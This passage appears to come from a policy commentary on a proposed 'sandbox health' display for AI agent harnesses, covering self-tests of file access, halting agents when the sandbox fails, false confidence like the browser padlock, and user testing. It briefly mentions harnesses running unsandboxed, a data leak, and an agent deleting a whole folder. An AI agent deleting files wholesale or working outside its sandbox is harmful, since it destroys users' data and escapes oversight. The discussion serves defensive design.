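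The display would help with silent failures, such as a misspelled settings file or a harness that keeps running without its sandbox. To be useful to a bookkeeper, it would have to report something they could act on, rather than the sandbox's age, which means little to most people. The harness could repeat the kind of test Anthropic recommends, by trying to create a file outside the workspace, and then report, "Tested two minutes ago: the agent can't change files outside Invoices 2026." If the test failed, the harness should stop the agent, because a red light would only give the user another warning to interpret.

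Feng and colleagues acknowledge that poor measurements could persuade people that a broken sandbox is healthy. A working sandbox can also give people false confidence. A health display would probably have stayed green during the leak through Anthropic's own service. It would also have stayed green while an agent deleted everything in a folder it had permission to change.

For years, browsers displayed a padlock when the connection to a website was encrypted, and many people thought it meant the site itself was trustworthy. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood exactly what the padlock meant, and Google replaced it in Chrome in 2023. Similarly, a green light labelled "sandbox healthy" could easily lead people to share more than they should.

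Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators test how any required interface affects real users, and have evaluation organisations check that it works as described. To test the sandbox health display on users, researchers could give it to half the participants, then ask everyone which of their files the agent could delete and where it could send them. If those with the display gave worse answers, requiring it would do harm.
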